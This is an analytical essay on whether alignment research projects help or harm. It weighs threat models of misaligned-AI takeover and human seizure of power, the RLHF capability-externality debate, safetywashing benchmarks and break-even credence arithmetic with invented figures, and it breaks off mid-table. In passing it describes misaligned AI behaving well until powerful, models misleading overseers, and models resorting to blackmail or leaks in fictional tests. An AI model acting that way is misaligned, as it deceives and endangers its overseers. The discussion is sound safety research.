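# Complex cluelessness and sign uncertainty in judging alignment research projects

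## How a project's value depends on what one thinks will go wrong

Alignment research is the part of AI safety that tries to get AI systems to do what people want. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) calls a system aligned, in a narrow technical sense, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. The work is mostly engineering and experiment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's approach. Researchers there look for ways to check the output of systems that may know more than their checkers, use those checks to train the systems, and work out where checking is needed for good behaviour to hold up in new situations. As a second line of defence in case the training fails, they treat the system as an untrusted insider, monitoring it and limiting its access.

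Many people do alignment research to prevent a catastrophe, but they disagree about which catastrophe is coming, and whether a project helps depends on which of them is right. A technique that makes AI systems more obedient helps if the danger is disobedient AI, but it may do harm if the danger is the person giving the orders. A researcher can end up in what philosophers call complex cluelessness, with specific reasons to expect good from a project, specific reasons to expect harm, and no clear way to weigh them.

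### Three accounts of catastrophe

A threat model is an account of how AI would cause a catastrophe. Dougherty and Pfau, in *Threat Models (AI)*, call it a story of how a particular risk plays out. Rohin Shah, in his slides *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, divides the story into a development model of how people come to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, which Shah uses loosely for any powerful AI system) and a risk model of how AGI then leads to disaster. Without a development model, a proposed solution may not fit the systems people actually build. Shah also remarked that the field did not yet have compelling examples of either model, which is a reason to be cautious about probabilities assigned to them.

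The best known threat model is takeover by a very capable misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its designers intended. Power, resources and freedom from human interference are useful for almost any goal, so an AI that could disempower humanity would have a reason to do it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung take two objections seriously. One is that moderate power may serve most goals about as well as extreme power and be easier to get. The other is that training may produce a collection of context-specific habits with no single goal behind them. They reply that takeover would be easy for a sufficiently superior system, and that any AGI could probably plan and would recognize that power is useful. They consider the argument credible but don't claim it has been established.

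In an exchange reprinted in the forum post *Quotes*, 80,000 Hours podcast host Rob Wiblin said that similarly well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2.

In the second threat model, a few people use very powerful, obedient AI systems to take control of a country or the world, perhaps covertly or by manipulating populations into accepting them as leaders. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that this requires alignment, at least to some degree, because nobody can set up a dictatorship with an AI that ignores instructions. The people seeking control may be outsiders, the developers themselves, or a government that controls the developers.

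The third is a race in which one of several competing companies or countries releases a system before anyone has found out what is wrong with it. This can cause a disaster even if no person or machine wants one. Shah and colleagues warn of a "race to the bottom on safety" under competitive pressure. Alignment research can add to the danger because solving a problem can remove a reason to wait. As Wei Dai argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), that leaves less time for the problems that decision-makers do not see.

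These scenarios can overlap. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about how a small group could use AI to seize power, argued that people attempting such a coup would have to trust their AI so much that a misaligned system could easily take power for itself.

### Putting numbers on a project

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. Someone with a credence of 45% in a threat model thinks it a little less likely than not.

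A project's value is the difference it makes compared with a baseline, which is what would happen if the researcher did not do it. Usually, someone else would eventually do the work. If another group would publish the same technique six months later, the project's value is that of having the technique six months sooner, which may be positive or negative.

Whether someone judges work helpful or harmful can depend entirely on what they think would happen without it. In the October 2025 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at the AI company Anthropic, considered what would happen if everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies. He thought progress would slow only slightly, because plenty of other developers want to race, and that the result would be worse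 on balance. Someone who expects a large slowdown may judge a job at an AI company harmful.

Expected value is the average of a project's possible values, each weighted by how likely one thinks it is. For example, a hypothetical technique might make AI systems follow their operator's instructions more reliably. If misaligned takeover is the main danger, the technique is worth +10, because it keeps AI under human direction. If the main danger is that people use AI to seize power, it is worth −8, because it gives them a more reliable tool. If its main effect is earlier deployment, it is worth −1. These numbers are invented, and only their signs and relative sizes matter.

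| What matters most | Credence | Value against the baseline | Credence × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI | 45% | +10 | +4.5 |
| Seizure of power by people | 45% | −8 | −3.6 |
| Earlier deployment | 10% | −1 | −0.1 |
| Expected value | | | **+0.8** |

A colleague could agree with every figure in the value column and still reach the opposite verdict. With credences of 20%, 70% and 10%, the expected value is −3.7. With 70%, 20% and 10% it is +5.3. The three people have no quarrel about the technique, only about the world into which they would release it. (How little credence has to move before the sign changes is a separate calculation.)

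The table simplifies in at least two ways. It treats the three stories as exclusive, although they can overlap, and each entry in the value column is an average over many possible outcomes. But the conflict it shows is real. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss representation engineering, a family of methods for changing an AI model's behaviour by intervening on its internal representations. They argue that where users can apply these methods, systems follow instructions more precisely and so become more dangerous in the hands of users with dangerous aims. They offer no figures and call the matter "necessarily speculative", so their argument supports the minus sign in the second row but doesn't settle whether 8 is the right size.

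### Sign uncertainty and its neighbours

Sign uncertainty means not knowing whether a project's value relative to the baseline is positive or negative. It is easy to mistake for other complaints about research projects.

High variance is different from sign uncertainty. It means that a project's possible values lie far apart. A project whose value will fall between +1 and +100 has high variance but no sign uncertainty, because it helps in every case. A project whose value will be either +0.1 or −0.1 has almost no variance, but its sign is uncertain.

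A project can be good in expectation even when nobody can tell beforehand whether it will help. Suppose it has an even chance of +100 and of −20. Its expected value is +40, and stays positive as long as the bad outcome is less than five times as likely as the good one. A researcher who accepts risk can reasonably go ahead. The decision is harder when the sign of the expected value is itself in doubt. A participant in the forum discussion *What's the clearest example of a complex cluelessness sign flip* makes a similar distinction. On this view, one can be confident that a project is good in expectation despite a wide range of possible results, but that confidence is undermined if it depends on arbitrary choices, particularly about how to allow for considerations nobody has thought of.

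The sign is less certain for the invented technique. Its +0.8 is the sum of +4.5 and −3.7, which nearly cancel, so anyone who doubts the credences also has reason to doubt that the total is positive.

The technique's expected value is only +0.8 because it has large but opposite effects in the two cases that carry 90% of the credence. When Wiblin talked to Karnofsky, he separated whether safety work makes a difference from whether that difference is good. He thought almost all safety work would most likely make no difference in the end, but that where it does, some of it is meaningfully more likely to help than to hurt. A low chance of making a difference reduces the size of a project's expected value but doesn't change its sign. For example, if half of all credence went to worlds in which nothing goes badly wrong and the technique is worth nothing, the +0.8 would become +0.4.

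Another objection to a project is that the researcher's time would be better spent on something else. A project worth +3 is a poor choice for someone who could do one worth +5, but it still does good. To distinguish this objection from a claim of harm, we should measure a project's value as if the researcher would otherwise spend the time on something that doesn't affect AI. A researcher with no better option should then take on the +3 project, but should not take on one worth −3 even if they have nothing else to do.

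### Karnofsky's odds

People in the field have this worry about their own work. In 80,000 Hours' October 2025 interview, recorded that July, Wiblin asked Karnofsky whether someone on a well-defined safety project could be about 60% confident of doing good, or whether the odds were more like 51 to 49. Karnofsky said he tends to think "it's worse than 51/49", and that the figure will get closer to "50+ε%", where ε is very small, as people discover more considerations. That still puts the odds slightly in favor of helping.

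Karnofsky was talking about AI projects in general, including his own, and counting their effects over billions of years. Wiblin suggested odds of 60 to 40 for work on alignment, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models) and security, judged 20 to 50 years later. Karnofsky agreed that such odds become more reasonable as the scope shrinks, but said that most people who go into AI safety do so for the larger scope.

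Part of his reasoning is the conflict in the table. He fears that either AI systems or the wrong humans will take over the world, and he thinks that making one less likely can make the other more likely. The larger part has little to do with AI. He said that anyone who judged malaria nets by their effects on all future generations would also find the odds close to even. AI is somewhat special because, for nearly anything a person tries to do, some coalition is trying to do the opposite, whereas in global health nearly everyone wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases.

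Karnofsky nevertheless works on AI safety and calls it "a great cause to work in". This is consistent because expected value depends on how large the help or harm would be, as well as on the chance of each. If help and harm would be equally large, odds of 51 to 49 give an expected value of 2% of that size, which may exceed a sure but modest good when the stakes are enormous. Expected value can even be positive when harm is more likely than good, as with the invented technique, which is 55% likely to do harm and 45% likely to do good, but whose good would be enough larger than its harm to make up for the odds.

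His estimate is a guess made in conversation, not the result of a calculation or a survey. He also has a large financial stake in Anthropic, and his wife is its president and a co-founder. Admitting that his work may do harm goes against that interest, but if nearly everything in AI is about as likely to do harm as good, the charge that working at Anthropic does harm is weaker.

Wiblin objected to Karnofsky that if the field doubled every kind of safety work at once, the odds of a better outcome would surely be higher than 51%. Karnofsky agreed, because noise falls as the sample grows. This holds if the projects' outcomes are independent. For example, if each of 10,000 equally important projects independently has a 51% chance of helping and a 49% chance of doing equal harm, the chance that they help on balance is about 98%. But projects that depend on the same threat model do not have independent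 outcomes. If the real danger is people seizing power, a hundred techniques for making AI more obedient will probably all do harm, and starting a hundred more will not average out the error.

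## Ways an alignment project can do harm

An alignment project can achieve its goals and still leave the world worse off. It can speed up AI development or hasten the release of systems that aren't ready. It can convince people that a danger has passed when it hasn't, or give a reliable tool to someone who shouldn't have one. Even people who accept that these effects exist often disagree about their size.

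### Faster progress

A capability externality occurs when safety research unintentionally makes AI systems more powerful or useful. A method that makes a model behave better also makes it a better product. That attracts customers and investors, whose money pays for larger models, and powerful AI arrives sooner. The speedup does the most harm if the danger is misaligned takeover and the remaining safety work takes years, or if a race is already making developers careless. Someone who expects a slower pace to give a worse developer the lead may not consider the speedup harmful at all.

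Most of the argument has been about reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In RLHF, people choose which of a model's answers they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict these preferences, and then train the first to give answers that the second rates highly. OpenAI used the method to make ChatGPT. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023).

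His case for working on RLHF is that researchers cannot get far with hard alignment problems before they have working solutions to easy ones. Many plans for aligning very capable systems have people rate the systems' actions, perhaps with help from other AI systems. Before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments, so they took no interest in what would go wrong with such training. Once RLHF worked, people could study its failures in real models and build on it. For example, a proposal called debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, uses much the same training components.

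Christiano also thinks the acceleration was small. When he wrote, RLHF mattered little to companies' revenue, training models to imitate good examples worked nearly as well, and somebody else would have developed RLHF before long. He thinks holding back a useful method gains less time than it seems, because people underestimate what AI can do, invest too little, and then catch up abruptly when they notice. He would rather the training runs that produce transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, since cheap runs leave more room for spending to jump. In a later footnote, he made a "wild" guess that his work at OpenAI, including early language model training, had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

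A critic in the comments on Christiano's post thought the effect was much larger. ChatGPT had just set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and the critic attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, partly because earlier chatbots had failed by saying controversial things. Their estimates moved closer after they compared their assumptions about investment. Christiano estimated that AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, while the critic estimated eight to sixteen weeks. Half of the critic's estimate would make RLHF responsible for one to two months. Christiano's estimate implies a much smaller effect for RLHF, because he thought that training on good example dialogues would have produced nearly the same product.

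A later comment offered some evidence against him on that point. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, behaved so badly that the commenter called it "economically unviable", and Microsoft had apparently trained it without RLHF, though that was a guess.

Christiano was more persuaded by the objection that he could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime, because the methods meant to build on it did not work well on models of GPT-3's size. He had misjudged the model size those methods needed by a factor of about 100. This reduces the benefit of his early work but not its downsides.

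In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), Michael Nielsen wrote that Paul Christiano had only partly faced up to how much Christiano's work would hasten dangerous systems. Nielsen compared ChatGPT with Tay, an earlier Microsoft chatbot that users could easily get to do terrible things. If ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, he thought, AI would still be a minor news item. He was "genuinely torn" about practical alignment work, which might be humanity's only chance of building safe systems, or might speed up an almost certainly bad outcome in return for a very small improvement in the odds.

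By 2025 Nielsen had come to believe that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had raised the odds of human extinction or a comparable disaster, although he hoped he was wrong. His main worry in *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) is that artificial superintelligence (ASI) will help people find cheap, easy ways to kill most of humanity, such as an engineered virus. Whether an AI obeys its user makes little difference to this danger. If he is right about the threat, alignment work has much less benefit but still does the same harm. He calls it "market-supplied safety", because companies will pay for it anyway, and recommends work on governance, defences or a slowdown instead.

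If the market will supply alignment work anyway, as this argument assumes, one more researcher adds little to safety but also little to the pace of AI, because somebody else would have done the same work. The job is then more a waste of time than a danger. The charge of harm is stronger against people who were unusually early, as Christiano was, or unusually good.

A researcher who wanted to avoid all capability externalities would have to give up most work on real systems, because unreliable AI is hard to sell and anything that makes it more reliable is worth money. Christiano thinks this would be a bad trade, because the alignment community would gain only a small delay and would have no experience of putting its ideas into practice when it needed to. He compares the policy to opposing improvements to the tax code in the hope that more painful taxes will turn the public against new ones.

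A strict rule still has some merit. Researchers at AI companies have a strong incentive to find that the work their employers want is also good for safety, and "avoid useful work" is harder to interpret in their own favor than "weigh the costs and benefits". A commenter on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* believes that fear of advancing capabilities has done more harm through missed ideas than good through delay. Another commenter had the opposite impression, but admitted that the question would be hard to study without bias.

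People disagree about interpretability for similar reasons. Someone who understands how a network computes its answers may be able to design a better one, and people who worry about this cite H3, a language model architecture from 2022, as a possible early case. Others replied, not long after ChatGPT came out, that they could not name a leading model whose accuracy had improved because of interpretability. But companies want more than accuracy, and they would also benefit from learning why a model makes false statements or ignores instructions. If interpretability has done little for capabilities so far, that may be because it has not yet explained very much, in which case its effect on capabilities will grow as the research succeeds.

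Automating alignment research would make the two kinds of work even harder to separate. An AI system that can design and run alignment experiments can probably do the same for experiments that make AI more powerful, and the company that owns it decides how much of each it does. Building such a system helps if safety research would otherwise fall behind, but does harm if the company mostly uses it to speed up capabilities work. Nielsen sees a related difficulty in the work he prefers, which is building defences outside the AI companies. As more of the world's ingenuity comes from AI, the people doing this work will have to rely on the companies' systems, which makes the companies stronger.

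### The "Safetywashing" correlations

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tried to measure how far safety and capabilities overlap. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and found the single weighted combination of scores along which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capabilities score. They then ranked the models by this score and by performance on a safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 100% when the rankings are identical and close to zero when they are unrelated. They called any correlation below 40% low. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

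| Benchmark | How it scores a model | Correlation with capabilities | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | A language model grades answers to 80 multi-turn questions | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users vote for the better of two anonymous answers | 62.1% | 61.5% |

Researchers commonly used both benchmarks as measures of alignment. A company could train a larger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. The correlations are weaker evidence that alignment research speeds up AI, because they show that more capable models tend to give answers people like, not that working to make answers likeable also makes models more capable. Neither benchmark tests for the kind of misalignment that would lead to a takeover, so an AI that was waiting for a chance to take over could do well on both.

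Later measurements have not found one stable relationship between safety and capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of how inclined models are to act dangerously as agents, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's safety score and its Chatbot Arena rating. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a small exploratory study, found that the correlation can depend on the metric. It used R-Judge, which asks a model whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. The models' average accuracy on safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. For accuracy on the safe records alone, the correlation was 0.16, although it had been 0.85 in an earlier test of only nine models. In a different test, models that scored better on knowledge were somewhat more likely to resort to blackmail or leaks in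 fictional scenarios.

Safety may not be a single property that capabilities can correlate with. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently.

### Earlier deployment

Solving a safety problem can bring forward the release of AI that companies can already build. Wei Dai's argument to this effect in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* runs roughly as follows:

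1. Some safety problems are legible, which means that company leaders and policymakers can see and understand them. Others are illegible, because they are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot.
2. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI, or to allow others to, while legible problems remain unsolved. They may well deploy one with unsolved illegible problems.
3. Solving the legible problems therefore brings deployment forward.
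4. Some illegible problems could lead to an existential catastrophe, and earlier deployment leaves less time to solve them.

Wei Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems, meaning those that leaders readily understand, has low or even negative expected value. He counts getting AI to refuse to help terrorists as a problem that is legible to most AI companies, and lists philosophical problems in alignment among the illegible ones. He argues that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution before deploying AI.

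A project can therefore go from helpful to harmful partway through. Wei Dai thinks that once researchers have drawn enough attention to an obscure problem for leaders to understand it, they should consider moving on to something else, as long as there are other problems that leaders don't yet understand. A commenter objected that understanding usually comes gradually, and that working on a solution is a good way to make a half-understood problem clearer.

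The third step assumes that the legible work removes the last obstacle to deployment. If leaders are waiting for solutions to five problems, the release date depends on whichever solution comes last, and solving one of the other four a year early does not change it. Even when legible work does hasten deployment, losing the extra year does little harm under this threat model if nobody would have spent it on the illegible problems.

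Several commenters disputed the second step, the claim that leaders would wait. One called it "the halt assumption" and pointed out that AI development had not stopped even though alignment problems were still unsolved. About a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving the chatbot Grok, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with its maker, xAI. Another commenter expected competition to lead companies to deploy a system even after being clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems. A third thought AI companies had inherited the software industry's habit of releasing programs early, letting users find the faults, and correcting them afterwards, which the industry adopted when programs moved from CDs to servers.

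If these commenters are right, the release was coming anyway, so solving a legible problem is useful and does not hasten it. But the Grok example shows only that a government bought from a company after an embarrassing scandal. Leaders who tolerate that may still be unwilling to release a system they believe might cause a catastrophe.

Wei Dai responded to a similar objection by suggesting a narrower claim, which replaces "legible safety problems" with problems that are likely to delay deployment. The conclusion still follows for those problems, but there may not be many of them. His examples include political bias at xAI and models that openly wish for human extinction. People working on problems that would embarrass a company or drive away its customers have reason to take the argument seriously, but it has much less force for projects on problems that no company would delay a release to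 fix.

Another commenter distrusted the form of the argument, which blames an improvement for other people's bad responses to it. Wei Dai answered that the case against capabilities research has much the same form, since even a dangerous AI does harm only if people deploy it too soon or fail to secure it. This is a fair reply to someone who already accepts the case against capabilities research, but someone who doesn't could take the resemblance as a reason to doubt both arguments.

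Wei Dai also discusses a defence, which he attributes to Christiano, that researchers may have to solve a legible problem, such as aligning current models, before they can attempt a less legible one, such as aligning models that people cannot supervise directly. He asks whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer to work on. One commenter thought that many practical safety researchers already look for problems that companies are ignoring. In the commenter's view, these researchers disagree with Wei Dai mainly about which problems those are and whether companies will notice them unaided before deploying very powerful AI.

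One commenter reported caring slightly less about protection against AI-assisted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks because of this argument. But that protection may also prevent attacks directly. It does net harm only if the earlier deployment it allows causes more harm than the prevented attacks would have.

### False assurance

A partial fix can remove the symptoms of a problem and leave the cause. If people believe the problem is gone, they may use the system more widely or stop looking for a real solution. Suppose a fix halves the chance that a system will fail dangerously in any one job, and managers then give it three times as many jobs. The expected number of dangerous failures rises by half. It would have fallen if they had given the system fewer than twice as many jobs.

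An alignment project can do harm by hiding a problem without fixing it. This matters most under the threat model of misaligned takeover, because a system with the wrong goals may have good reason to behave well until it is powerful. RLHF is the usual example, since it rewards answers that look good to the people judging them, including some that aren't good. A commenter on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* worried about this more than about losing time, and thought that progress on legible problems often makes the illegible ones "actively worse". Another worry is that a partial fix removes obvious failures that would have served as warnings.

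Christiano replies that researchers who want to see what RLHF hides can still train models without it. They can also train a model with weak human judges and have stronger judges check the results, which gives them realistic examples of a system misleading its overseers. He thinks developers without RLHF would try many cruder fixes before looking for anything deeper. His reply is persuasive about what researchers can study, but less persuasive about what everyone else will believe, since customers and politicians see only the finished product.

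Safety tests can give false assurance too. According to Wang and colleagues, about 53% of the records in R-Judge are unsafe, and its headline score rewards finding unsafe records but gives no direct credit for recognizing safe ones. A model that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree. A developer who chose a model by this score alone might make a worse choice than one who had never seen it.

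Desai and colleagues found a similar problem with BBQ, a social bias test. Ranking models by BBQ accuracy gives an order closer to their ranking on reasoning tests than to their ranking on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is also often the only bias result companies report for a new commercial model. Better reasoning could raise that score while leaving the model as biased as before in other respects.

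### Success that serves the wrong people

Alignment can also do harm by working as intended. People who seized power in the past needed soldiers, officials and engineers, some of whom could refuse. AI systems that could do the same jobs and always obeyed would remove that check. Under this threat model, the hypothetical technique that made AI follow instructions more reliably was worth −8.

No one has yet taken over a country this way, and the known cases are smaller in scale. Nielsen mentions the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose early releases came with some safeguards that users quickly removed. He expects the safeguards on more powerful systems to be removed too. In his view, even if one company learned to build superintelligent AI that was perfectly safe by its own standards, others would use its ideas to build systems that met different standards. He doubts, for example, that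 Vladimir Putin shares his idea of safety, and other developers might be incompetent.

Some people believe that a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover. Even if they are right, it does not follow that alignment work does harm. Suppose a technique lowers the chance of AI takeover by *a* percentage points and raises the chance of human takeover by *h* points, and that the losses from these outcomes would be *A* and *H*. The technique does harm if

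*h* × *H* > *a* × *A*.

If an alignment technique lowers the chance of AI takeover by four percentage points and raises the chance of human takeover by one, it would do harm only if human takeover were more than four times as bad as AI takeover. But if AI takeover was unlikely to begin with, the technique might lower its chance by only one point and raise the chance of human takeover by two. It would then do harm even if human takeover were only 60% as bad as AI takeover.

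In 2025 Tom Davidson, who has also worked on AI-enabled coups, considered whether a takeover by misaligned AI would be worse than one by a human. A misaligned AI might kill everyone and use the world for purposes that no person could see any value in. A human ruler would probably keep some people alive, would share most ordinary human pleasures and affections, and might become kinder with age. But people who seize absolute power are likely to be unusually ruthless, and some enjoy cruelty or want revenge. Their deaths might not end the regime either, since obedient AI could keep carrying out their wishes.

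Developers also train AI systems to be honest and considerate, and some of those traits might survive in a system whose goals had otherwise gone wrong. But if a system seized power, its training would have failed in at least one important way, so its earlier good behaviour is poor evidence of how it would rule. These considerations are not enough to estimate the ratio of *H* to *A* reliably.

One reply is that alignment doesn't have to mean obedience to whoever gives the orders. Developers can train a system to refuse to help with a coup, and they need alignment techniques to do it. This works only as long as the people attempting the coup can't retrain the system. A commenter on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* raised the same difficulty about AI that accepts correction, since someone has to decide when and how to correct it.

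A takeover may still happen without alignment. The commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that plotters who trusted a misaligned AI might lose control to it. In that case *a* and *h* rise together, and alignment research determines whether the plotters or the AI end up in charge.

Nielsen recommends that researchers ask whether their work makes AI companies "more central and powerful" or builds capacity elsewhere in society. He puts most alignment research in the first group. This test makes sense for someone who mainly fears a seizure of power, but it leaves out any effect the work has on preventing misaligned takeover. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that if a single AI will end up dominating the world, then aligning it is the goal. Nielsen answered that the focus on alignment has probably hastened such an outcome while making it less likely to happen at all, and he called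 the issue "genuinely very complicated".

### Schmied's list

Elias Schmied published *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* in June 2026. He knew of no good existing list for AI safety work in general, and he included only the ways he takes seriously. The list includes capability externalities, false assurance and human takeover. Under capability externalities, he mentions that AI safety activity contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If those companies made AI progress much faster, that speedup could matter far more than the few weeks at issue in the argument over RLHF.

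Schmied also lists harms that have little to do with how well a technique works. Bad regulation can make things worse, and activism can turn people against the cause. Safety work might create an adversarial relationship with AI systems, whose own interests may matter morally. The field may lose integrity as it grows and becomes more professional. Technical researchers face the political risks even if they stay out of politics, because their results influence policy. For example, an experiment that made alignment look easy might weaken support for regulation.

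He left out several possibilities he considers minor or unlikely, such as losing credibility if predicted disasters don't happen. The list doesn't include probabilities or sizes for the harms, so we can't infer from its length whether they outweigh the good.

Schmied puts the chance that AI safety work has been net positive so far at "maybe 60%", but says he has no properly considered view and holds the figure with very little confidence. The estimate covers the whole field, including whatever part it played in founding three of the largest AI companies. A small project with no such connections might therefore have much better odds, and a project that gives a powerful tool to one company might have worse. He worries that people in the field often seem more confident than he is, and that this confidence makes them too ready to act.

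## How small a change in credence reverses the verdict

Schmied's 60% was a guess about a whole field, but if we have numerical estimates for a single project, we can calculate how much someone's credences must change before the verdict goes from yes to no. We keep the project's value in each threat model fixed and change only the credences.

### Finding the break-even point

The simplest case has two threat models. Suppose a project gains *a* if the first is right and loses *b* if the second is right. (Here *a* and *b* are values, not percentage points.) Someone who gives the first a credence of *p* has 1 − *p* left for the second, so the expected value is

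*p* × *a* − (1 − *p*) × *b*.

This is zero when

*p* = *b* / (*a* + *b*).

The project is good in expectation for anyone whose credence in the first threat model is above the break-even credence, and bad for anyone whose credence is below it. The break-even credence is 50% if the gain and the loss are equally large, and 10% if the gain is nine times the loss. For the hypothetical technique, which gains 10 under misaligned takeover and loses 8 under a seizure of power, it is 8/18, or about 44%.

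This leaves out earlier deployment, the third row of the original table. With three or more threat models there are many ways to redistribute credence, so there is no longer a single break-even credence. But we can still find the smallest amount of credence that has to move, which is the break-even shift:

break-even shift = |expected value| / (best value − worst value).

The vertical bars denote absolute value. Moving credence from one threat model to another changes the expected value by the amount moved times the difference between the project's values in the two. This difference is largest between the models where the project's value is highest and lowest, so the smallest shift in credence that brings the expected value to zero is between those two.

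The technique's expected value is +0.8 and its best and worst values are 18 apart, so its break-even shift is 0.8/18, or 4.4 percentage points. If a researcher started with 45% credence in each of the two main threat models and moved to 40.6% in misaligned takeover and 49.4% in a seizure of power, they would have no reason to prefer doing the project to not doing it. Other shifts would have to be larger to break even. For example, a shift from misaligned takeover to earlier deployment would have to be 7.3 points.

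The formula works only if the threat model that loses credence starts with at least as much credence as the formula requires it to lose. Suppose a project is worth +10 under misaligned takeover, +3 under seizure of power and −1 under earlier deployment, with the same credences of 45%, 45% and 10%. Its expected value is +5.75, and the formula gives a shift of 52 points, but misaligned takeover has only 45. Moving all 45 to earlier deployment leaves an expected value of +0.8, and reducing that to zero takes another 20 points from seizure of power, so the break-even shift is actually 65 points. A project with a positive value in every threat model has no break-even shift, because no redistribution of credence can make its expected value negative.

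### Two projects, one set of doubts

A second invented project is worth +10 if the main danger is misaligned takeover and −1 in each of the other two cases. It might be a study of how training produces unintended goals, which would be of very little use to someone trying to seize power. The table compares this project with the technique and includes the two colleagues who accepted the values assigned to the technique but had different credences. It lists credences in the order misaligned takeover, seizure of power, earlier deployment.

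| Project | Credences | Expected value | Best minus worst | Break-even shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | 45%, 45%, 10% | +0.8 | 18 | 4.4 points |
| Technique | 20%, 70%, 10% | −3.7 | 18 | 21 points |
| Technique | 70%, 20%, 10% | +5.3 | 18 | 29 points |
| Second project | 45%, 45%, 10% | +3.95 | 11 | 36 points |

The first and last rows describe the same person, who is equally unsure in both about what will go wrong. A change of 4.4 points in credence reverses one verdict, but reversing the other takes a change of 36 points. The two colleagues would also approve of the second project, though they disagree about the technique.

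A verdict is fragile when a project's possible values have opposite signs and similar sizes, because the break-even point is then near the middle of the scale, where undecided people are. Being unsure which catastrophe is coming isn't enough by itself. The second project breaks even when credence in misaligned takeover is about 9%, and someone has to be fairly sure that the danger lies elsewhere before they get that low. The absolute size of the values doesn't affect the break-even point. A project worth +0.1, −0.08 and −0.01 would have the same break-even shift as the technique, although much less would be at stake.

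The table also shows that a verdict's fragility depends partly on who is judging the technique. The two colleagues reach opposite verdicts, and both verdicts are fairly secure because each colleague has a strong opinion about the main danger.

If half of all credence goes to worlds in which nothing goes badly wrong, the technique's expected value halves, as before, and its break-even shift also halves, to 2.2 points. If those worlds get 90%, the shift is less than half a point. But the credence in misaligned takeover shrinks too, so the shift is always about a tenth of that credence. If we ignore earlier deployment, the technique helps whenever misaligned takeover is more than 0.8 times as likely as a seizure of power, however likely both are. Surveys usually ask for the overall chance of a catastrophe, which doesn't give this ratio.

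### How far apart people are

Many policies that make AI easier to control also concentrate power, and policies that spread power can make AI harder to control. In a November 2025 interview with the AI policy researcher Helen Toner for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin said that which policies a person favours depends "quite sensitively on the relative risk" of losing control and concentrating power. He gave a range of 0.1% to 50% for the chance of a catastrophic loss of control. People at 50% see concentrating power as a sad necessity, he said, while people at 0.1% think it creates much more risk than it removes.

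His range is easily wide enough to reverse the verdict on the technique. Suppose two people both put the chance of a seizure of power at 5%, and ignore earlier deployment. The technique then breaks even when the chance of misaligned takeover is 4%. Its expected value is about −0.4 for the person who puts that chance at 0.1%, and +4.6 for the person who puts it at 50%. It would still be negative for the first and positive for the second if they shared any other figure for a seizure of power from about 0.13% up to 50%.

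Wiblin was giving an impression of what informed people think, and he named only the extremes. People who worry a lot about losing control of AI may also worry a lot about coups, in which case the ratio between the two risks varies less than either risk does. He also thinks that most technical research agendas help with both dangers, or help with one without making the other worse. For example, a method for finding hidden goals in a model could expose both goals that training produced by accident and secret loyalties that someone had planted. If he is right, the technique discussed earlier is an unusually awkward case, and many alignment projects look more like the method for finding hidden goals.

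Toner described a belief that could shift credence by far more than 4.4 points. If AI remains a tool with no agenda of its own, there is little risk of AI takeover, but people can still use AI to concentrate power. Someone who became convinced that AI will remain a tool would move nearly all their credence out of the first threat model. Toner said she did not yet know whether it would.

Few surveys compare separate AI risks, but *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) does. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, once assuming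 that companies and governments take no additional precautions and once assuming that they take cost-effective ones. The highest level, catastrophic, meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democratic norms.

Three of the 24 risks roughly match the three threat models. These are the average chances the experts gave of catastrophic harm by 2030:

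| Risk in the study | Closest threat model | No additional precautions | Cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI misalignment | Takeover by misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% |
| Power centralization | Seizure of power by people | 18.0% | 11% |
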